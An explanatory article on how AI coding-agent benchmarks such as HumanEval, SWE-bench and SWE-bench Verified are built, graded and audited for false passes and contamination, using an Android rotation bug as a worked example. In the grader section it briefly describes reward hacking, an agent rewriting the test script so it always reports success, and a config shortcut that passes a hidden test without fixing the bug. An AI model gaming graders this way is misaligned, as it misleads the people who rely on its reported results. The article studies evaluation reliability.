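# Benchmarks for AI coding agents in software and Android development: how they are built and what their scores show

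## What a coding benchmark consists of

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers give each task to an AI system, run the code it produces and report the share of answers that work. The well-known early benchmarks for language models, from around 2021, consisted of short puzzles that a single function could solve. Newer ones use real software projects to test agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. AI companies publish the scores when they release a model. Software teams look at them when choosing a tool, and researchers when deciding whether a new method is worth pursuing.

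The meaning of a score depends on small decisions that builders make about each task. These are easiest to see in a single example. The one below is invented, but real tasks are built in much the same way.

### From bug report to verdict

An open-source Android app keeps track of expenses. One of its users files an issue, meaning a written report of a fault or a wish: after typing an amount and a note, the user turned the phone sideways, and the form was empty again. A maintainer of the project soon finds the cause. When a phone rotates, Android by default destroys the Activity, the object that hosts what is on the screen, and creates a new one to fit the new shape, as Android Developers' *Handle configuration changes*, a page of Google's documentation for app programmers, explains. The app kept the two typed values in a place that disappears along with the old Activity. The maintainer switches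 them to `rememberSaveable`, a function that saves small values so that the new screen can restore them, writes a test, and submits both as a pull request, a proposed change for the project to review. The project accepts it. (The bug is a classic. Android Developers has a beginners' exercise built on Dessert Clicker, a toy app whose sales figures drop back to 0 for reasons of this kind.)

A benchmark builder later turns the pull request into a task. The builder lightly rewrites the issue as an instruction that text in the form must survive whenever a change of settings, such as rotation, makes Android rebuild the screen. The codebase from just before the fix becomes the starting point. The maintainer's change becomes the reference solution, often called the gold patch, and the maintainer's test becomes a hidden test, which the agent will not see. In Harbor, a framework for running such tasks,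 a task is a folder with an instruction file, a settings file, instructions for building the environment, a script that applies the reference solution and a script that runs the tests, according to Harbor's *Overview*.

The builder then checks that the hidden test fails on the old code and passes on the reference solution. A test that passes on the old code does not detect the bug. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that passing on the reference solution shows both that the task is solvable and that the grader works.

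A program starts a container, a sealed-off environment that holds the project and the tools for building it, and passes the instruction to the agent. The agent searches for the code that draws the form, edits two lines, builds the app, runs the tests that were already in the project, and stops. Its changes are called a patch. The test script then adds the hidden test, builds the app again and launches it on an emulator, which is software that imitates an Android phone. The test types an amount and a note, rotates the emulated phone and checks that the text is still there. The script also runs the older tests, to catch a patch that fixes the form but breaks something else. It writes a 1 to a file if every test passes and a 0 otherwise. The benchmark's score is the average of these numbers over all its tasks.

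### What each part can get wrong

The instruction can leave out something that the tests check. For example, the hidden test might also kill the app while it is in the background and check that the text is there on return. An agent might have moved the two values into a ViewModel, a standard Android object that outlives the Activity. This fixes rotation, but a ViewModel does not survive when the system kills the whole app, according to Android Developers' *Save UI states (Views)*. The agent would fail for missing a requirement it was never given. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a solution. It cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which some tests depended on a file location that the instructions never mentioned.

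The environment can leak information or run short of resources. Anthropic found that Claude did better on some internal tasks because it had read the version history left over from earlier attempts. A container with too little memory lowers scores by causing good work to fail, often in several attempts at once.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the software that starts the runs and collects the results, but "harness" alone usually means the software around the model.) A score always reflects both the model and the harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. After a researcher fixed the grading and switched to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Among other faults, the original grader had rejected 96.12 because the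 expected answer was 96.124991 followed by further digits.

Most of the problems are in the grader. Researchers once marked generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for running tests instead, because many different programs do the same job. They showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones. But tests check only what their author thought of. In the expense app, an agent could add one line to the app's settings file declaring that the app will handle rotation itself. Android then doesn't restart the Activity when the phone rotates, so the text stays and the hidden test passes. The text is still lost when the user switches the phone to dark mode. Google warns programmers against this shortcut in its documentation.

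A *false pass* occurs when the grader accepts a wrong or incomplete solution. The builder could prevent this one with StateRestorationTester, which Android Developers' *Save UI state in Compose* recommends for checking that values come back after the system recreates a screen. But such a test has to call the function that draws the form by its name and with its exact inputs. If the agent chose the ViewModel and changed those inputs, the test will not compile against its patch. The grader then rejects a correct solution, which is a *false failure*. Making a test stricter to prevent false passes often causes false failures.

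Three more terms describe ways a score can mislead. *Contamination* means the model was trained on the task or its solution, which is a risk whenever both come from a public website. *Cheating*, or reward hacking, means the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task, for instance by rewriting the test script so that it always writes a 1. *Saturation* means scores are so close to the top that the benchmark no longer separates the best models.

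An honest attempt can produce a false pass, as the dark-mode case shows, and so can cheating. Android Developers publishes a list of failure types for Android Bench 2.0, Google's benchmark for app development. The list includes only cheating under false passes, so it has no category for an honest but incorrect patch that passes a weak test.

### Scores over repeated attempts

The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that fully satisfy the grader. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. Two further measures describe what happens over several attempts. Chen and colleagues popularised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service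 agents, where a customer gets only one attempt and expects it to work. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

If an agent solves the expense-form task 80% of the time and gets four attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The probability that it succeeds all four times is 0.8⁴, or only 41%. The 99.8% figure is relevant if something can pick out the working patch from the four, which the hidden tests can do but a user generally cannot. The 41% figure is relevant to anyone who wants to use the agent's patches without checking them.

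In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run the task n times, count c successes, and ask what would happen if they drew k of those n runs at random:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The bracketed terms count the ways of choosing k runs from a group. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Using the observed success rate of 0.8 as p in p⁴ would have given 41%. Chen and colleagues warn that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, while the shortcut for pass^k gives estimates that are too high.

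A benchmark must calculate these figures for each task before averaging them over all tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass rate of 50%, as does an agent with an even chance on every task. Over four attempts per task, the first agent scores 50% both for at least one success and for four out of four, while the second scores 94% and 6%.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, and found that an unchanged agent's score could move by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. One of them, the open model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for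 it, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So a good part of its score came from tasks it solved nearly every time, and it hardly ever solved many of the others.

The independence of runs is also an assumption, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that repeated runs often violate it. Leftover files and overloaded machines, the environment faults described above, can make one run's result depend on another's.

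### Why Android apps are harder to test

Testing a Python library is simpler than testing an Android app. A Python test calls a function and compares the result with the expected one, often in a fraction of a second. An Android app must first be built. A tool called Gradle fetches the libraries the app depends on, compiles the code (mostly written in Kotlin in newer projects), and packages everything into an installable file. One mismatched library version can stop the build and prevent any tests from running.

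An Android app's output is a set of screens. Newer apps describe them in Jetpack Compose, a Kotlin toolkit in which functions draw the screen from the current data, and older ones use the Views system. It is hard to express whether a screen looks right as an expected value that a test can check.

An app also has little control over when Android rebuilds its screen or shuts it down. Besides rotation, Android can rebuild a screen when the user changes the font size or language, folds the device, or puts two apps side by side. From Android 17 on, some changes that seldom require a full rebuild, such as plugging in a keyboard, no longer trigger one by default, so a test that relies on such a change can exercise different behaviour on a newer emulator. When memory runs low, the system can kill an app in the background, and Android Developers' *Activity state changes* notes that the app's final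 clean-up step may then never run. Bugs in how an app handles these events appear only when someone performs the right sequence of actions. In Android Bench 2.0, one agent added video playback that worked, except that the video kept playing after it had scrolled off the screen.

Programmers use two main kinds of test. A unit test checks a small piece of code alone, usually on the programmer's own computer. An instrumentation test runs on a phone or emulator. Android Developers' *Fundamentals of testing Android apps* describes how the system installs a second app beside the one under test, and this second app sends taps and reads what appears. Simulators such as Robolectric blur the division because they can run whole screens on an ordinary computer. Unit tests are fast, but they depend on how the programmer arranged the code, and an agent taking the benchmark may reasonably arrange it differently.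 Instrumentation tests accept a wider range of solutions because they mostly check what a user would see.

They are also slow and unreliable. After each tap, the test must wait until the app has finished reacting, and if it checks too early, correct code fails. Programmers call a test flaky when it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and Android Developers' *Big test stability* names this timing problem as a primary cause. In a benchmark, a flaky test can fail a correct solution by chance.

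Many Android projects avoid the trouble of running tests on a device or emulator. *Android Instrumentation Testing in Continuous Integration* (Parsazadeh, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) examined 4,518 open-source Android repositories that already run automatic checks on new code and found that only 481 (10.6%) included instrumentation tests in those checks. With the most common kind of emulator setup, half the runs took more than 12 minutes. With rented device labs, about a third of the runs failed before any job had started. Anyone turning old pull requests into benchmark tasks will therefore often find no dependable device test to reuse and have to write one.

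The computing demands are also heavy. Harbor lists a minimum of 8 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and 120 GB of free disk space to run the 100 tasks of the first Android Bench, on a machine that can run an emulator inside a virtual machine. Features that rely on a physical camera or a Bluetooth accessory must use software substitutes in the emulator.

### Two questions about any score

An agent's 80% score on a benchmark of tasks like the expense form is an accurate measurement if the patches that passed fix the bugs, those that failed do not, and the agent did the work itself. People can check this by reading the agent's transcripts, repairing tests and running everything again.

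Fixing a benchmark's tests cannot show whether its scores predict anything outside the benchmark. That takes other evidence, such as whether maintainers would accept the patches or whether a company's programmers get more done. In one example from Anthropic, Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its own tests asked for code in a single step and missed the model's gains on longer work. Anthropic gives no sign that the tests marked answers wrongly.

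If contamination has let a model memorise the maintainer's fix for the expense form, its patch works and passes the hidden test. The verdict is correct, but it is very weak evidence of how the agent would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

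## From single functions to real repository issues, 2021 to 2024

### HumanEval

Chen and colleagues wrote 164 problems with tests, so that they could mark code by running it, and released the set in July 2021 as HumanEval. Each problem contains the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, often with a worked example. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem check the result. In one of the easier problems, the model has to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. In a harder one, it gets a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and has to write the function that unscrambles it.

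They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on code from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their repositories (each a project's code and the history of its changes). GitHub already contained solutions to existing puzzles. For example, more than ten public repositories had solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that had supplied part of another benchmark.

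The first model tested on HumanEval was Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on 159 GB of Python code. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt, while GPT-J, an open model whose training text included some code, solved 11.4% and GPT-3 solved none. So in 2021 the benchmark clearly separated models trained on a lot of code from other models, and larger versions of Codex did steadily better than smaller ones. Codex's success also varied widely between problems, from 90% of attempts on the list problem to 0.5% on the unscrambling problem.

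### Why HumanEval stopped telling models apart

Scores soon reached about 90%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the problems, and *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% for a system that used GPT-4 in several cooperating roles. If we treat the 164 problems as a sample of all similar problems that could be written, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way. A gap of two or three points between strong models is therefore weak evidence that one programs better than the other.

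The scores were also too high, because the tests were weak. Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem. A program then produced many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list. They ran each model's code and a correct solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Their extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 76.2% on it. One false pass they found was a ChatGPT function that should have returned the items common to two lists in sorted order. It sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the result to a type of collection that does not preserve order. The original tests happened not to expose this error.

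Better tests also changed the models' ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+, though WizardCoder led by only two problems. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

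Writing the problems by hand did not keep the answers out of training data either. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell et al., 2024) searched two large collections of training text, the Pile and the Stack, for HumanEval's reference solutions. It found matches for 12.2% of the problems in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. The Pile dates from 2020, before HumanEval existed, so its matches must be functions that other programmers had written independently. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, scored 30.5% on all the problems but 22.6% on those without matches in the Stack. Memorization may explain some of that difference, but functions that many people have already written are probably also easier.

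Deliberate or careless training on the problems has a much larger effect. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama on reworded HumanEval problems, and its score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. Filters that look for shared runs of words often miss such rewordings.

Even so, HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems, were still the most reported benchmarks on public leaderboards in mid-2024, according to *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024). But even a perfect set of short functions would cover only a small part of a programmer's job. The research group Epoch AI points out that engineers mostly work in large repositories, where they fix bugs, add features and reorganise existing code.

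### How SWE-bench turned pull requests into tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the tasks in *SWE-bench* from that kind of work. They built them in much the same way as the expense-form task, but mostly with scripts, which went through each project's whole history.

They first collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django, a toolkit for building websites, and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. They kept only pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. A script identified links to issues from phrases such as "fixes #24" and test files from the word "test" in their file paths. These conditions left 11,407 candidates.

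The script then split each pull request into changes to test files, which became the hidden tests, and all other changes, which became the reference solution. The issue's title and text became the instruction. The script separately stored comments made before the first version of the fix as possible hints, but the experiments did not use them.

The next step was to recreate the codebase as it was before the fix. Git, which records a repository's history, can restore the files exactly. Running them is harder, because a Django release from several years ago may need old versions of Python and the libraries it uses. Jimenez and colleagues read the documentation for each release of each project and worked out by hand which versions it needed and how to install it. They also made their own copies of the repositories so that later changes to a project's history could not break a task.

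Finally, they ran the tests twice for each candidate, first with only the new tests added and then with the reference solution added as well. They discarded a candidate if the installation or a run failed, or if no test changed from failing to passing. They also discarded it if the first run produced an error typical of a test that calls a function introduced by the fix, because nobody else could be expected to guess a name that the fix's developer chose freely.

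Filtering left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests. More than half came from two projects, Django with 850 and the mathematics library SymPy with 386. The web toolkit Flask supplied 11.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Comparing the two runs gives two sets of tests for each task. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass in both runs and check whether a patch breaks something that used to work. In the expense app, the test that rotates the phone would be fail-to-pass and the older tests would be pass-to-pass.

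A patch solves the task only if every test in both sets passes, and a test that does not run counts as a failure. The grader ignores tests that fail even with the maintainer's reference solution, because an agent should not have to do better than that solution.

The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks whether the agent did what it was asked to do. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original pull request edited, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed.

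### The first scores

In a typical SWE-bench task, the agent gets an issue of about 140 words and a codebase of almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The reference solution changes about 15 lines, usually in one function.

The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue and put as many as would fit into the prompt. The model then had to write the whole patch at once, without opening other files or running code, so it was not working as an agent. With a medium-sized prompt, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%. More than half of the patches it wrote from the search results were too badly formatted for the grading program to apply to the codebase.

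The 2% score was therefore due to a primitive harness as well as the models' limits, and better harnesses raised scores quickly. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench and 43% of SWE-bench Lite, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Lite is a subset of 300 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues chose because they were more self-contained, to make testing cheaper and less discouraging. GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with one called CodeR.

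### What the design gained and what it assumed

SWE-bench used problems that real users had reported and maintainers had considered worth fixing. Nobody had to read the answers, because the projects' own tests graded them. New tasks also took little work to create, apart from setting up old environments. To train models, Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 more examples from 37 other projects, using a looser version of the same procedure that did not require tests.

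They also saw the ready supply of tasks as a defence against contamination, since a builder can make new ones from issues filed after a model's training ended. To check the existing tasks, they compared results on those fixed before 2023 with results on those fixed later. Claude 2, when given the right files, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They took the small difference as a sign that models were not simply reproducing later versions of the code. But Claude 2 solved only 110 tasks in this setting, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

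SWE-bench's design rested on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* later spelled out: the issue describes the problem well enough for an engineer to know what a correct solution looks like, and the tests check for that solution and nothing else. But people write issues for maintainers who know the project and can ask questions, and the author of a pull request writes tests for one particular fix, often after discussing it with the maintainers.

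A scikit-learn task shows how both assumptions can fail. A user noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect on a text-processing function and asked whether they were missing something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work. But the maintainers decided to phase it out, and the hidden test requires a warning that says so in exact words, including two future release numbers. They chose the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see. Removing tests that call newly invented functions does not catch this case, because the function already existed.

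### How OpenAI and outside developers made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, as one measure of how well a model can work on its own. A benchmark with many unsolvable tasks would make models look less capable than they are, so OpenAI, together with SWE-bench's creators, hired 93 developers with Python experience to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks.

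Its own engineers first rated 50 tasks with great care and used these as an entrance test for the developers. Three of the developers then rated each task independently. They saw the issue, the reference solution and the tests, and answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 3, roughly as follows:

| Rating | Is the issue clear enough to attempt a solution? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
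|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, it is clear what a solution must do | Yes |
| 1 | It has gaps, but there is a sensible reading | Most would, but some unusual ones might fail |
| 2 | It is vague, and several readings are possible | Some perfectly reasonable ones would fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check for something else |

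They had to explain each rating in writing. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and they reported any other serious fault. The instructions use the scikit-learn task as an example that rates 2 for clarity and 3 for its tests.

OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed every task that got a 2 or a 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other serious faults. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Of all the tasks reviewed, 38.3% had an issue that was too vague and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct solution, so at least 31% had both problems. From the roughly 540 tasks left, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. It published the resulting 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024.

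One critical developer out of three was enough to remove a task, and the developers often disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was just over 0.2 for the clarity of the issues and 0.41 for the tests, below the minimum of about 0.67 that researchers usually want. Oliva and colleagues then had seven software-engineering researchers answer the same questions about 840 tasks from another collection, and agreement was no better. They concluded that what counts as a clear issue or an adequate test is largely a matter of judgement. They also estimate that the checking for Verified took about 2,265 hours of work, or 80 minutes for each task examined.

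A rough calculation suggests that the developers rejected some workable tasks. With the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried, its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified and 16% of the full SWE-bench. If it had solved a third of the sound tasks and none of the others, it would have scored about 10.5% on the full benchmark. It therefore probably solved about 8% of the tasks that the developers would have rejected. OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous, but accepted losing some workable tasks to be more confident in the ones it kept.

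The questions were mainly about false failures. None directly covered whether a wrong patch could pass, though a developer who noticed this problem might report it under other serious faults.

### Why laboratories quoted Verified

GPT-4o's score doubled partly because Verified is easier. Developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with 9% of the 500 tasks in Verified. But OpenAI found that scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly for the easier tasks. This is what one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

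SWE-bench Verified appealed to companies announcing new models. Developers had checked that people could solve its tasks, so low scores were harder to blame on the benchmark. It also cost less to run than all 2,294 original tasks, which mattered once agents started taking hundreds of steps on a single issue. Grading had become more reliable too. SWE-bench moved to containers in June 2024, according to its website, and this reduced the number of patches that failed only because someone had set up the environment differently. OpenAI presented Verified as the replacement for both the original benchmark and Lite, which gave everyone the same 500 tasks to report on.

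Anthropic reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, against a previous best of 45%. It said SWE-bench was popular because the tasks came from real projects, there was still plenty of room to improve, and the benchmark measured a whole agent, so outside developers could compete by building a better harness around the same model. Measuring whole agents also made scores harder to compare. The 49%, for example, came from a harness that Anthropic had written for its own model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

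By July 2025 Oliva and colleagues were calling Verified the de facto benchmark for software engineering, and companies routinely advertised their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes it as a standard figure in announcements of leading models, but explains why the company had stopped reporting it. Scores now have little room left to rise, since the leading system had reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026, according to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

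Some of the later problems were foreseeable in 2024. Anthropic reviewed failed attempts and found patches that solved the issue but failed the hidden tests, even though the tasks had been screened. When OpenAI released Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen some of the tasks.

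## First audits: weak tests and remembered answers, 2024 and 2025

The screening for SWE-bench Verified did not directly check whether a wrong patch could pass the tests, and it could not account for models whose training data included the tasks. Outside researchers began to investigate both problems in late 2024.

### Reading the patches that passed

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied SWE-agent running GPT-4, which then led the SWE-bench leaderboard. Its official results listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks (12.47%) as solved, and according to the logs, every test had passed for 251 of them. Three of the researchers independently compared each of these 251 patches with the maintainers' fix, then settled disagreements in a group discussion.

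They judged 78 of the patches (31%) to be false passes. Of these, 32 did the wrong thing, 37 fixed only part of the problem, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference solution. Another 82 patches (33%) belonged to tasks where the issue or its comments contained the solution. One SymPy issue included the exact code needed. If we count only the remaining 91 patches, the score falls from 12.47% to 3.97%.

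False passes account for only 3.4 points of that drop, leaked solutions for 3.6, and the 35 patches without confirming logs for the other 1.5. A patch that an agent copied from the issue still fixes the bug, so the pass is correct, though it is weak evidence of the agent's skill. The number of leaks may also be too high, because Aleithan and colleagues assumed that agents see the issue comments, whereas Jimenez and colleagues withheld them in the original SWE-bench experiments.

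Judging patches by reading them is also error-prone. One patch published as an example of a wrong patch comes from a Django task that asks for a way to go backwards through an ordered set, which Django stores as the keys of a dictionary. The reviewers rejected the agent's patch because it reversed only the dictionary's keys, while the reference solution reversed the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should behave identically.

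The screening for Verified had not removed these problems. Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 (22%) of the same agent's 112 passing patches on Verified to be wrong and found leaked solutions for another 37. Excluding both groups would lower the agent's score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

### Running more tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) relied more on running code in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They collected the 877 passing patches that three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, produced on Verified.

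They first ran all of each project's tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. After excluding tests of formatting rules and tests that were flaky on the reference solution, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed. For example, CodeStory's patch for one Django task changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, apparently making it incompatible with the existing decoder. This check alone lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

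They then built PatchDiff, a program that uses a language model to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both patches to filter out flaky tests. It found that the agent's patch behaved differently from the reference solution in 260 cases, or 29.6% of the total.

A patch can behave differently from the reference without being wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They found that 22 were wrong and 4 were right, but could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not say what should happen. In one of these, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib had reported a crash when saving a figure as a Python object. The agent's patch stopped the crash, but a reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The canvas remains accessible in the maintainers' version, but the issue doesn't mention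 it.

Extrapolating from this sample, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were 6.4 points too high on average. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

### A wrong patch that passes

The mathematics library SymPy represents a point in the plane as a `Point2D` object, which does not allow imaginary coordinates. SymPy computes the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises an error if Python treats the result as true. For an ordinary number such as 1, the imaginary part is 0, which Python treats as false, so there is no error.

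SymPy also has a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated. In this mode, it keeps the imaginary part of 1 as an expression instead of simplifying it to 0. Python treats that expression as true, so SymPy rejects the ordinary point (1, 2) with an error about imaginary coordinates. A user reported this as a bug.

The maintainers changed the check so that it raises the error only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This fixes the error the user reported for the point (1, 2), and the patch passes the hidden tests because none of them uses an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off. PatchDiff generated a test that does, using the point (i, 1). The maintainers' version correctly raises an error, as the original code did, while CodeStory's version creates the invalid point.

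### What a larger sample found

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, checked patches from many more agents, 44 on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard and 45 on the Verified leaderboard as of mid-December 2024. They used GPT-4o to write extra tests for about $1.60 per task. Two researchers with experience in software testing reviewed each case where an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results.

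The new tests showed that the original tests for 36 tasks were inadequate. In one of these tasks, a function in the charting library seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

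Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads test results from SWE-bench's logs. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description on the next, and the program mistook the description for the name, so in one task it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362". Correcting such errors changed the test lists for more than half the tasks on both leaderboards and exposed more false passes. In total, they found 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified. The leaderboard scores add up to roughly 3,400 passing patches on Lite and 7,500 on Verified, so about 5% of the passes on Lite and 2% on Verified were false.

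The three estimates for Verified are 22%, 11% and 2%. The 2% is best read as a minimum, because it includes only errors that the new tests or the corrected log reader happened to catch. Yu and colleagues did not run the projects' other test files, which alone caught 7.8% in Wang and colleagues' sample. The 22% is based on one older agent and on reviewers who made at least one doubtful judgment. The 11% has the best support because it combines running the code with checking by hand, though it depends on a sample of 77. If it is right, an agent that scores 60% has really solved about 53% of the tasks.

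### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Adding tests cannot detect memorization, because a remembered patch is usually correct. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam therefore tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on a task that should be hard without prior knowledge. Each model received the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and had to name a file that needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the reference solution edits.

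| Source of the issues | Number of tasks | Accuracy across the models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 57–71% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular Python projects, such as pandas and PyTorch | 245 | below 53% |

OpenAI's o3 scored the 76%. Some issues mention the right file, but when Liang and colleagues removed issues containing file paths or import statements, accuracy was still highest on Verified and much lower on the other projects.

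In another experiment, they deleted the functions that the reference solution changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in a model's answer also occurred in the real code (a token is a word or a piece of one). The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

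Finally, they showed models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The experiment had no comparison group, and some fixes change only a line or two, which a good programmer might guess, so it is unclear how much of the 31.6% came from memory.

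### What else could explain the gap

Liang and colleagues distinguish between remembering a particular task and being overly familiar with SWE-bench's twelve projects. Comparing Verified with newer issues from the same projects bears on the first, and the gap is only about 8 to 10 points at either end of the range. Part of that gap could arise because OpenAI's developers removed vague issues from Verified, and a clear description makes it easier to work out which file is at fault. The function-writing experiment is stronger evidence, since a clear issue would not usually reveal the exact wording of the code.

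The larger gap, between SWE-bench's projects and the other seven, is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues argue that a model with a general knowledge of popular Python projects should do as well on the other seven, since they are also famous. But a model could also do worse on a project because it has more files, or file names that are harder to guess from a description of the problem. PyTorch, for instance, is a huge codebase, much of it in C++. Liang and colleagues compared project sizes for two other benchmarks in the study, but not for these seven projects.

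Familiarity with a project is also an advantage at work. A programmer who has worked on Django for years knows where the form code is without looking. A model with the same knowledge will be useful to Django's maintainers, and its score reflects that. But the model may not perform as well on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

Direct tests of recall are less open to such explanations. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI later tested could reproduce reference solutions or exact task details for some Verified tasks.

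### Ways to prevent contamination

The most common defence, which Jimenez and colleagues had suggested, is to use tasks newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench, from 2024, collects programming-competition problems and labels each with its release date so that testers can leave out the older ones, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, both from 2025, apply the same idea to issues from real projects rather than short puzzles. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first version of SWE-bench-Live had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and that a program rather than a person selected them.

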